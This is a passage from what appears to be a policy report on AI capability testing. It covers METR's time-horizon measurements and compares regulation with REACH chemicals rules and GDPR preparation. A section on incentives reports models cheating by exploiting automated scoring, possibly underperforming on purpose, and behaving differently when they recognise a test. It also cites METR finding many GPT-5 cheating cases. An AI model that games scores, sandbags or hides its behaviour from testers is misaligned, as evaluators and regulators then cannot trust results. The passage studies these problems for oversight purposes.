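METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that further trains an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, but not marginal risk, which would require a comparison with people who had no AI model.

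That comparison is getting harder to make. In an earlier METR trial, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models seemed to speed developers up, but METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or held back work they expected AI to speed up. Many also had AI agents working on several tasks at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took.

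Holding tasks back can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose developers have 100 tasks that each take ten hours. AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the true saving is 25%. If the developers hold back 40 of the 50 tasks that AI speeds up, the other 60 take an average of 9.2 hours with AI, and the saving appears to be only 8%.

Laboratory biology trials can avoid this problem, since the researchers set the tasks and can recruit novices who have no similar work of their own. Their main weakness is that models improve before the results arrive, as in the long trial that Anthropic supported. Nobody has established that biology follows the trend in software tasks, but if it did, the models tested in a six-month trial would have about a third of the time horizon of the newest models when the results arrived.

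A law could hardly require a trial like this before every release. Researchers could instead run one occasionally to learn which scores on quick tests correspond to real help in the laboratory, then use the quick tests for each new model. But Anthropic's models already pass most of its quick biology tests, so someone would have to write harder ones first.

### How large the error is

METR gives a confidence interval with each time horizon. The last column of the table shows the interval's width in months of progress, assuming horizons double every 3.6 months. For Opus 4.6, the top of the interval is about 12.5 times the bottom, which is 3.6 doublings, or 13 months.

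| Model | Set of tasks | Time horizon | Confidence interval | Months of progress spanned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 minutes | 6 | METR |
| GPT-5 | Original | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.7 hours | 7 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 13 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Enlarged, January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 8 | METR |
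| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged, January 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 13 | Cotra |

In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its test set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This made the estimate for Opus 4.5 much more precise, but when Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, the uncertainty returned to its previous level. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the uncertainty grew because Opus 4.6 could do nearly all the tasks. A government that had waited from early 2025 to early 2026 would have had better tests, but about twice as much uncertainty about the newest model.

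Changing the tasks can also change whether a model crosses a threshold. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the original set and 214 minutes on the enlarged one, so a law covering models with horizons above three hours would not have applied to it until 2026. Some of the human times are also estimates, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found the trend much more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. Varying the assumptions about how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were off by as much as people differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by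 28% to 47%.

Forecasters can work from the trend in horizons, but regulators setting a legal threshold need to know the level. They could partly avoid this problem by comparing a new model with an older one on the same tasks. If the human times are all too long by the same proportion, both horizons are overstated by that proportion and their ratio is still right. The law could then require extra safeguards for any model with, say, four times the horizon of a named model that people have used safely for a year. Regulators would still need a set of tasks that includes some the new model can't do.

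### Bringing out the best performance

Elicitation depends on both the model and the software around it. METR first tests each model on a small practice set of tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then tests the model on a separate, larger set and checks whether the model had enough computation to finish.

In January 2026, METR also changed the software it uses to run its tests. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different scores. METR ran three models with both versions on the enlarged task set and found almost no difference.

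When a skilled team makes a serious effort, the choice of software seems to matter less than the choice of tasks. A law would also have to deal with teams that are less skilled or would prefer a low score, and we can learn little about them from METR's comparison.

The number of attempts also matters, though sometimes less than simple probability suggests. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help mainly with the mixed third, and would probably raise the share of tasks it could complete to about two-thirds. By contrast, a model with a 50% chance on every attempt at every task would almost certainly succeed within ten attempts. A regulator who sees only the average can't distinguish the two, so a law should require results for each task.

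### The race between tests and models

A set of tasks has tenfold headroom if it can reliably measure a time horizon ten times as long as that of the best current model. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, which would use up that headroom.

The EU postponed its high-risk duties for stand-alone uses by 16 months, long enough for time horizons to grow 22-fold. Those duties don't depend on time horizons, but the comparison gives an idea of how much can change during such a delay. The table also shows two slower rates that METR has estimated, and growth over three years, the length of the moratorium in the draft Great American AI Act.

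| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 16 months | Growth in three years | How long tenfold headroom lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 10-fold | 22-fold | About 1,000-fold | 12 months |
| 131 days (models since 2023, January 2026 estimate) | 7-fold | 13-fold | About 330-fold | 14 months |
| 196 days (models since 2019, January 2026 estimate) | 4-fold | 6-fold | About 50-fold | 21 months |

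METR's experience fits the fastest rate fairly well. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The best model's time horizon was about an hour, so it could grow roughly sixteenfold before reaching the length of the longest tasks, which would take a little over 14 months at the fastest rate. In May 2026, about 14 months after introducing the measure, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The match is partly luck, since METR had enlarged the task set in January and already described it as nearly saturated in its February report.

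The calculation assumes that the trend continues, which is less likely over longer periods. The thousandfold figure for three years is best read as a sign that nobody can now design a test for the models of 2029.

It also assumes that each tenfold increase in task length is equally hard for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each tenfold increase, so the assumption is reasonable for current models. But it is uncertain for tasks lasting days, because the data include few of them.

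The software trend may not apply to other dangers. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the time horizons were very different and some of the data were weaker. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Practical biology is harder to check, so a good test of laboratory work might stay useful for longer than a software test.

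Building harder tests takes METR much longer than running them. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and horizons grow by only about 9% in two weeks. But timing two people on each of 31 tasks that take a 40-hour week would take 2,480 hours of skilled work, which is more than one person does in a year. According to Faisal, METR added much longer tasks for its November update but relied mostly on estimated human times. It can therefore measure more capable models, partly because it accepted less certainty about what the scores mean.

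AI models can't yet design evaluations for the testers. METR asked models to design new ones, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models are getting closer. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. If models learn to write good tests, test design could speed up as other work does, though a regulator might hesitate to use a test written by the model it is meant to assess.

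Cybersecurity tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and describes this as the limit of what the benchmark can measure. A perfect score shows that a model has the abilities the benchmark covers, but not how far its abilities go beyond them, so the benchmark could not distinguish this model from a far more dangerous later one.

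A statute that named particular tasks could therefore be out of date before it took effect. It would be safer to make developers responsible for keeping the tests hard enough. If a model came close to the maximum score, its developer would have to find a harder test or apply the safeguards as though the model had the dangerous capability. Developers would then have a reason to pay for harder tests.

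### Reasons to do well or badly

A model can get a high score without having the ability being tested, by exploiting a flaw in the task's automated scoring. METR looks for this by hand, with keyword searches and with AI models, and several people review suspicious runs before it settles the scores. A model could also do badly on purpose. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

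According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning in the summer of 2025 and concluded that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, though it found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. This was an advance, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation and on GPT-5's reasoning reflecting what the model was actually doing.

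Deliberate changes in a model's behaviour during testing are a greater problem for tests of what it tends to do than for tests of what it can do. Retrieving a hidden file from a practice network shows that a model is able to do so, but a model that declines to sabotage its user may be declining only because it has detected the test. METR is considering highly realistic simulations but doesn't know whether they are feasible. It is also exploring ways to detect from a model's internal activity whether it is reasoning about being tested.

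Developers can also affect the result through what they let outsiders publish. Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies, where they see far more than the public does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could help its competitors.

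Outsiders can't check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions, and METR itself says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The company may well be right that publishing it would help rivals, and METR was free to say which findings depended on it. But a regulator could not responsibly restrict a model based on conclusions it couldn't check. It would need the legal power to see the evidence in confidence, which better evaluation science can't supply.

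### Where measurement has gained on capability

Testers have made the most useful progress on cyberattacks. A computer can check whether a model broke into a system, and the evidence from Mythos was convincing enough to change policy in Washington. But the best models now reach the maximum score on some tests, so testers can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can measure how dangerous it is. A law could reasonably use such tests to trigger safeguards, but not to certify that a strong model is safe.

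Biology tests have fallen behind because quick tests no longer offer much reassurance and the trials that could replace them are slow. A law covering biological risk would have to rely on judgement, or require safeguards when a developer can no longer show that the risk is low.

Testers can measure the automation of AI research much better than they could in 2023, when the time-horizon measure did not exist. The trend in time horizons is well established, but each new model strains the method. METR has few tasks that require judgement, such as choosing a research direction, and Matt Putz of METR, quoted by Faisal, calls such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Tests of whether a model would deceive people or resist control are probably the furthest from being usable in law, because a good result may only mean that the model recognised it was being tested.

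Most of these improvements came without a legal duty to test. METR introduced the time horizon before the EU's duties for general-purpose models or any American frontier law took effect. It enlarged its set of tasks because the old set was becoming too easy for newer models. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with METR's assessments, and both could use the results in applying the policies they had published for managing severe risks.

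Public institutes helped too. In January 2026, METR switched to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. METR describes Inspect as widely adopted and open source, so other testers can use it and compare results more easily. A government can fund such work whether or not it has passed rules for developers.

This progress gives some support to governments that expect tests to improve while they wait. But it depended on a few organisations with limited staff. In May 2026, METR listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time-horizon estimate, although that model had matched Mythos's capabilities. METR says it can't promise to cover every important model.

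It is too early to say how much legal duties would add to testing. The European Commission could not enforce the EU's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. From the record so far, laws seem like they could help most by getting more models tested and giving evaluators more access. Researchers have kept inventing better tests without a legal duty, but they can't make a company submit its model or reveal the evidence behind a result.

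## Chemicals: did test data come from waiting or from deadlines?

AI developers have cooperated with outside testers for only a few years, so it's hard to tell how much a legal duty would add. Chemicals regulators have a much longer record. By the early 1980s, accepted methods existed for testing whether a substance was poisonous, but companies in Europe and the United States could go on selling most existing chemicals without testing them. In 2006, the EU replaced its exemption with a series of deadlines.

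### Europe's exemption for old chemicals

From September 1981, companies had to test a new chemical and notify the authorities before selling it in the European Community. The roughly 100,000 substances already on the market were exempt. In *Strategy for a Future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the European Commission reported that these older substances still made up more than 99% of the total volume on the market, and that companies had notified only about 2,700 new ones.

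The Commission thought the exemption had also held back innovation. Companies had to do some testing on a new chemical once they sold as little as 10 kilograms a year, but they could sell thousands of tonnes of an old one without any. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to keep using an old chemical even if a new one might be safer. The transition clause in the EU's AI Act gives older high-risk systems a similar advantage.

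In 1993, the Community tried to fill the gap with a regulation on existing substances. Companies had to submit the data they already held on their larger-volume chemicals, but they didn't have to run new animal tests where data were missing. National authorities then shared out 141 priority chemicals and assessed the risks themselves. By 2001, they had finished only a small number. The Commission partly blamed the burden of proof. Authorities could demand new tests only after showing that a substance might present a serious risk, which was hard to do without test results.

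*Public Availability of Data on EU High Production Volume Chemicals* (Allanou, Hansen and van der Bilt, 1999) covered chemicals that a company made or imported in volumes above 1,000 tonnes a year. It compared the public data on them with the basic set of tests required for a new substance. Only 14% of the chemicals had the full set, 65% had part of it, and 21% had no public data. Some companies may have had unpublished studies, which these figures don't count.

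### The same trap in American law

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 chemicals in use without requiring their makers to test them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order tests, but it generally had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in large quantities and many people could be exposed. It also had to show that the existing data were insufficient. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 in almost three decades.

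In 1998, the EPA checked nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in volumes above a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year. It found all six basic kinds of test for 7% of them and none for 43%.

Data started to arrive before Congress changed the law. In the same year, EPA, the chemical industry's trade association and the campaign group Environmental Defense launched a voluntary programme, and companies eventually agreed to provide basic data on more than 2,200 high-volume chemicals. This is the best evidence from chemicals that a government can get data without a new statute. But the programme had target dates, companies had just faced bad publicity about untested products, and EPA could threaten to order tests on chemicals that nobody sponsored. In 2006, it ordered tests on 17 of them.

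Congress reformed the act in 2016, forty years after passing it. EPA can now order the tests it needs to review a chemical without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, explained this record in *Commons Ignorance* (2004). A manufacturer can usually study its own product more cheaply than anyone else can, but it has little reason to, because a worrying result can bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, while a reassuring one earns it little. If nobody studies the product, a person who falls ill will probably lose in court, because they must prove what caused the illness. Wagner argued that environmental law did little to counter this incentive and sometimes made it worse.

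Under the 1976 act, a company had to tell EPA promptly if it learned that one of its chemicals posed a substantial risk. But a company that ran no tests had nothing to report, which gave it a reason not to test. Lawyers who advise AI companies against putting dangers in writing are responding to a similar incentive.

Part of the problem was that companies withheld information they already had. In the early 1990s, EPA offered to cap the penalties for companies that handed over risk reports they should already have filed, and it received thousands. A duty to disclose can address this withholding without new tests, but it doesn't make companies run tests they have chosen not to run.

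Requiring a test before a chemical can be sold changes the company's incentive to test, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a chemical earns its maker €2 million and a proper test costs €100,000. There is a 10% chance that the test finds a hazard, which would cost the company €5 million in lawsuits and lost business. Testing therefore costs €600,000 on average, and a company that cares only about money won't do it voluntarily. If it can't sell the chemical without the test, it will test, because refusing would lose it €2 million to save €600,000.

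### How REACH's deadlines worked

The EU made data a condition of sale in REACH, the chemicals regulation it adopted in December 2006. Under the principle of "no data, no market", a company must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before it makes or imports a tonne or more of it a year. The company has to provide the safety information and show how people can use the substance safely, though *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements* explains that REACH isn't quite a system of approval before sale.

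Companies couldn't have done this at once for every substance already on the market, so the EU gave them up to 11 years. The table shows the deadlines for these substances, with examples of the tests that each production level adds.

| Deadline | Volume per company per year | Examples of added tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more | Further long-term studies, including effects on reproduction |
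| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 90-day toxicity study; effects on unborn young |
| 31 May 2018 | 10 to 100 tonnes | 28-day toxicity study; a first screen for effects on reproduction |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 10 tonnes | Short-term poisoning; skin irritation; damage to genes in bacteria |

According to *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*, the requirements accumulate, so substances in the top row need the tests in all four rows. Known hazards also gave a substance an earlier deadline. *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances* notes that the 2010 deadline covered substances of concern because they could cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction. These were due in 2010 even at one tonne a year, and substances very toxic to aquatic life were due then from 100 tonnes.

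The highest-volume chemicals came first partly because more people were likely to be exposed to them. Their makers could also better afford the tests and were more likely to have old studies on file. Spreading the work over a decade kept laboratories and the new agency from having to do it all at once. But *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* points out that volume is a crude measure of exposure because it ignores how people use a substance. Workers may handle thousands of tonnes of one chemical in sealed equipment, while a few tonnes of another end up in products that people touch every day.

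Volume therefore has much the same weakness as the compute thresholds in AI laws. It is easy to measure and related to danger, but often a poor guide to how dangerous a particular product is. The early deadline for substances known to be hazardous corrected some of these errors, but it couldn't catch a dangerous low-volume substance that nobody had tested.

The deadlines also didn't require companies to have finished every test. For the more expensive animal studies, a company could register on time by identifying the missing data and proposing a test, then run the test only after ECHA approved it. ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2018) records 806 decisions on such proposals, covering 1,588 requests for tests.

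In 2018, ECHA kept the general deadline but gave extra time in 477 cases where a company faced exceptional circumstances, according to its *General Report 2018* (2019). It received no reports that the deadline had disrupted the market.

### How much data arrived

By the end of REACH's ten-year registration period, about 13,000 companies had submitted 93,376 dossiers on 22,059 substances. *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances* says REACH prescribed the largest collection of chemical toxicity data in history. Some of that data was new, but companies had held some of it for years. REACH made them gather it in one place, and ECHA published much of it.

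Companies registered far fewer substances than expected. The 2001 forecast was 30,000, according to Food Packaging Forum. ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as REACH passes final milestone* (2018) reports ECHA's explanation that European production had changed in the 15 years since the estimate and companies had trimmed their product ranges. Some may have dropped a substance because registering it cost more than it earned. That could have removed a harmful product or a useful one, and we can't tell which from the total.

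*Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* found that only 19% of more than 20,000 registered substances had data on every area of health concern. For 62%, the data covered only short-term exposure, allergic reactions and damage to genes. This is mostly because REACH, by design, doesn't require companies selling small volumes to do the longer studies.

### What the checks found

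Under REACH, ECHA first checks that a dossier is complete, but not whether its data are good. A company with a complete but poor dossier could therefore keep selling its substance until someone looked more closely. ECHA originally had to make that closer check on only 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, according to Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR).

BfR and the German Environment Agency looked at far more dossiers. For the project's first screening, Springer, Herrmann and colleagues compared dossiers for substances above 1,000 tonnes with the law's requirements on eight subjects, such as damage to genes and how quickly the substance breaks down (*REACH Compliance*, 2015). Many dossiers had test results for a material other than the registered substance, or studies that didn't follow the official guidelines. BfR (2018) reported results for each subject after closer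 checks, and Oertel, Menz and colleagues completed the work on the 100-to-1,000-tonne band (*REACH Compliance*, 2020).

| Volume per year | What the percentages count | Compliant | Not compliant | Undecided | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more | 1,814 whole dossiers, first screening | One dossier | 58% | 42% | Springer and colleagues |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | Average across subjects, after closer checks | 31% | 32% | 37% | BfR |
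| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | Average across subjects, after closer checks | 45% | 24% | 31% | Oertel and colleagues |

The top row looks much worse than the others mainly because a whole dossier failed if any one of its eight subjects did. If failures were independent, a 10% failure rate on each subject would fail 57% of dossiers. Most failing dossiers had problems with only one or two subjects. These results do not show that 58% of these chemicals had no useful safety data, or that only one of 1,814 was safe to use.

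The undecided share matters too. On average, companies had departed from the standard test about 70% of the time. They usually relied instead on read-across, inferring a substance's effects from tests on a similar one. If two solvents differ by a single carbon atom and the body breaks both down the same way, a study of one may be good evidence of the other's effects. But small chemical differences sometimes have large effects, so the company has to justify the comparison. BfR found that these justifications were often inadequate.

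ECHA's own checks found at least one failure in 69% of the dossiers it examined for chemicals above 1,000 tonnes, and in 77% of those for chemicals between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. It had mostly picked dossiers it suspected of having gaps, so these figures are a poor guide to the rest. But when ECHA went back in 2017 to 756 items where it had found a failure or a company had proposed a test, 85% now complied.

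The data improved when ECHA pressed companies for them, but it could press only a few at a time. From 2008 to 2010, its first three years of checking, it examined 105 dossiers and adopted 12 decisions. In 2017, it adopted 139, each with about five requests for information. ECHA says the early cases gave it the experience to handle more. An AI regulator will probably also need to learn from early cases, which is a reason to start before the dangerous ones arrive.

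The earlier example helps to explain why so many dossiers were weak. Suppose the company can write a poor read-across argument for €20,000 instead of testing. The regulator checks 5% of dossiers, always spots a poor one, and then makes the company run the test. The poor dossier costs €50,000 on average, against €600,000 for testing at the start. A fine would have to reach €11 million to remove the advantage. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of dossiers checked to 20%, and at that rate a fine of €2.3 million would be enough.

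Many companies had better motives than this. REACH allows animal tests only as a last resort, so a company with a sound comparison to a similar substance is supposed to use that instead. But a regulator can't always tell whether such an argument is sound or merely convenient until an expert reads it.

Time alone hasn't fixed the gaps in the data. After the last deadline, ECHA concluded that knowledge was much better than before REACH, but that the data on many substances were still too poor to support immediate conclusions. According to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026), the agency's latest report still lists the availability and quality of data as problems, along with companies' failure to update their registrations on time.

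Limits on dangerous substances came more slowly than the data. Between 2012 and 2017, member states examined 221 substances that had raised concern and decided that 159 of them needed more information. By the end of the period, they had reached conclusions on only 74, and thought that 43% of those might need further controls. Governments that plan to require information now and set limits later should expect the limits to take years unless they also set a deadline for them.

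### The forecast of 54 million animals

Before the first deadline, the toxicologists Thomas Hartung and Costanza Rovida warned in *Chemical regulators have overreached* (2009) that Europe didn't have the capacity to do what the law required. They estimated that companies would have to register at least 68,000 substances, and possibly 101,000, while the EU had expected about 30,000. They calculated that even 68,000 would require 54 million animals and cost €9.5 billion over ten years, mostly to test for harm to reproduction.

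They had some reason to expect a large number of registrations. Companies that wanted to use the later deadlines had to pre-register their substances in 2008, and they pre-registered more than 140,000. The EU and its chemical industry had also grown since the official estimate. ECHA replied that many companies had pre-registered substances as a precaution and would never register them. It stood by the lower number of substances and estimated that testing would likely use about nine million animals.

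ECHA was right about the registrations. Hartung and Rovida revisited the number of animals used in *REACH out-numbered!* (2023), written with Francois Busquet and Marcel Leist. They reported that companies had used about 2.9 million animals by December 2022 in the main studies of reproduction, development and repeated exposure. They estimated that other tests had used another 0.6 to 3.2 million, for a total of 3.5 to 6.1 million. Studies involving a further 1.3 million were in preparation or under way.

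The low number of substances explains only part of the difference. The 2009 forecast assumed about 800 animals per substance, or about 17.5 million for the 22,059 substances that companies registered. The estimate for 2022 is between a fifth and about a third of that. This suggests that companies also did far less testing per substance than Hartung and Rovida expected, probably in large part because of read-across. The comparison is rough, since the registered substances may not have had the mix of volumes that the forecast assumed.

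The cost was also lower than forecast, at least up to the last deadline. The industry association Cefic put it at over €2 billion. That figure isn't directly comparable with the €9.5 billion, because it includes all spending on compliance and companies have had to run more tests since then.

Hartung and Rovida were therefore wrong about the total but right that laboratories couldn't run every standard test on every substance. Companies kept the workload manageable by substituting inference for experiments, which left a large number of claims that someone still had to check. According to *REACH out-numbered!*, ECHA rejected 75% of the read-across arguments it examined in compliance checks. Each rejection can mean that the company has to run an animal test it had avoided.

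AI laws may run into the same problem if testers are short of time or expertise. A developer could argue that a new model is so similar to an older one that the old results still apply. The EU's code for general-purpose models lets signatories skip outside evaluation of a model if they show it is as safe as one already assessed. That could save testers a lot of pointless work on minor updates, but regulators would need to decide in advance what counts as similar enough.

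### The revision that the Commission abandoned

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020, partly to improve the dossiers, but postponed the proposal several times. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission's internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal.

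The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) attributes the change of plan to high energy costs, foreign competition and the industry's wish for stable rules. The Commission doesn't intend to return to a full revision during its current term. It plans instead to amend the technical annexes with the help of national experts, which doesn't require a new law. These amendments could still lead to more data on small-volume substances, but a duty to register polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, appears to be ruled out. Lorusso's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 it was still unclear which changes the Commission would pursue.

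The existing deadlines and duties remain in force, but companies often import products without meeting them. In the latest joint inspections across 29 countries, one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. "No data, no market" works only if officials can keep unregistered products out. An AI law would face the same difficulty with foreign models that people can download.

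### Old tests and new duties

Europe's experience between 1981 and 2006 is the best evidence that waiting doesn't produce data by itself. New and old chemicals were sold in the same countries, often by the same companies, and laboratories could already run the same tests on both. Companies routinely tested the new chemicals because they had to, but in 1999 most of the old high-volume ones still lacked a basic set of public data.

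More recently, Britain left the EU's system in 2021, set up its own register and let companies carry over their EU registrations, with the full data to follow later. The government has since postponed the deadlines for that data. *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that most of the dossiers submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data because these transitional rules still applied. The reason is probably the cost of buying the right to reuse other companies' studies. It can't be immature science, since the same substances were already registered in the EU. A deadline would force companies to decide whether the British market is worth that cost.

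None of this proves that a deadline would produce a good test where none exists. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its first international guidelines for testing chemicals in 1981, so REACH could specify which studies companies had to run. Chemicals law is a good guide for frontier AI where accepted methods exist, such as for testing whether a model can break into a practice network. It is a poor guide where they don't, such as for testing whether a well-behaved model has recognised that it is being tested.

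One episode under REACH comes closer to the harder case. When companies began to propose tests for harm to reproduction, the standard study followed two generations of rats. In 2011, the OECD adopted a newer design that usually needs fewer animals. Member states couldn't agree on which study ECHA should require, so the decisions went to the Commission, which didn't settle the standard requirement until 2015. The dispute delayed the data even though companies had met their deadline.

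The duty also led people to improve methods. In 2015, after five years of seeing companies rely on read-across, ECHA published a framework for judging it. *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances*, which Hartung and Rovida helped to write, turned the registrations into a resource for predicting toxicity by computer. These advances improved existing toxicology and took years, but they would have been much harder without the data companies had to submit.

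A chemical doesn't change, so a study that arrives ten years late can still protect people, whereas after two years a report on an AI model may describe a model that hardly anyone uses. So a single date for the whole industry, like those in REACH, makes less sense for AI than a duty that comes due each time a developer releases a frontier model.

The other difference makes an AI regulator's job easier. ECHA received dossiers from about 13,000 companies and could examine only a small share of them, so a company could often file a weak dossier without being caught. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a properly staffed regulator could read every report they file. A company that expects an expert to read its report has much less to gain from writing a poor one.

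## Data protection: what happened in the GDPR's two-year preparation period

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data, in April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018. Companies and regulators therefore had two years to prepare for a law whose text was already final. A website that missed the deadline could stay online until a regulator intervened, whereas a company that missed its REACH deadline could no longer legally sell its chemical.

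### What regulators did with the two years

The GDPR left many practical questions open. For example, it requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", but does not describe what a consent pop-up should look like. National regulators answered such questions together in the Article 29 Working Party, which published a draft of each set of guidelines, took comments and adopted a final version. The dates below come from the guidelines.

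| Subject of the guidelines | Draft | Final version | Time left before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officers; moving data between services | 13 December 2016 | 5 April 2017 | 13½ months |
| Assessing the impact of risky uses of data | 4 April 2017 | 4 October 2017 | 7½ months |
| Reporting data breaches; profiling and automated decisions | 3 October 2017 | 6 February 2018 | 3½ months |
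| Consent | 28 November 2017 | 10 April 2018 | 6 weeks |
| Transparency | 29 November 2017 | 11 April 2018 | 6 weeks |

Regulators finished the guidelines on consent and transparency last, even though those topics affect almost every website. Companies could work from the drafts, but a cautious one might have waited for the final versions before paying for new software.

Certification took much longer. The GDPR encourages schemes in which an approved body checks how a company handles data, but it set no date for them. Luxembourg's regulator adopted the first national scheme in 2022, and the European Data Protection Board, which had replaced the working party, approved the first Europe-wide seal that October, more than four years after the GDPR began to apply. The missing deadline is probably only part of the reason, because certification is harder to set up than guidelines are to write. Deadlines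 don't guarantee results either, since Europe's standards bodies missed two for the AI Act.

### What websites changed, and when

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, tracked the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, a total of 6,759 sites after removing duplicates. They scanned the sites 12 times between January and October 2018, and used the Internet Archive to recover privacy policies from as far back as March 2016.

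Half of the privacy policies changed in the month before the deadline. If every company had updated its policy once, at a random time in the 25 months after adoption, about 4% would have done so in that month. More than 60% of policies had not changed in 2016 or 2017, although this figure comes from archived copies of only about 800 policies a year.

Companies that published late had not necessarily been idle, since a company might have spent 18 months finding out what data it held and published its new policy last. But the scans also covered what the sites did, which changed much less. In January 2018, the average site used 3.5 outside services that track visitors, and Degeling and colleagues found no significant change after the deadline. Only 37 sites had begun to wait for explicit consent before tracking people.

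Automated scans can easily mislead here. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) warns that a program that never clicks "accept" detects only what a site loads for a first-time visitor.

Degeling and colleagues' scans could not detect trackers that load only after a visitor accepts them, so tracking could appear to fall when sites had only started waiting for consent. This error would have exaggerated any improvement, but the scans still found none. Many sites were evidently loading trackers before visitors had agreed to anything.

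The deadline did produce visible changes. Between January and the end of May 2018, the share of sites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6% to 84.5%, and the share with a cookie notice rose from 46.1% to 62.1%. From June to November, each rose by only about one percentage point. The average policy also grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018, although the GDPR requires companies' explanations to be concise.

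In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the outside technology companies, or vendors, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the deadline, sites cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues report that both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators scrutinised most. Websites may have cut back because they feared fines and then relaxed when few came, but other explanations could also fit the pattern. For example, vendors may have fixed their contracts over the summer.

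### How many consent pop-ups met the minimum

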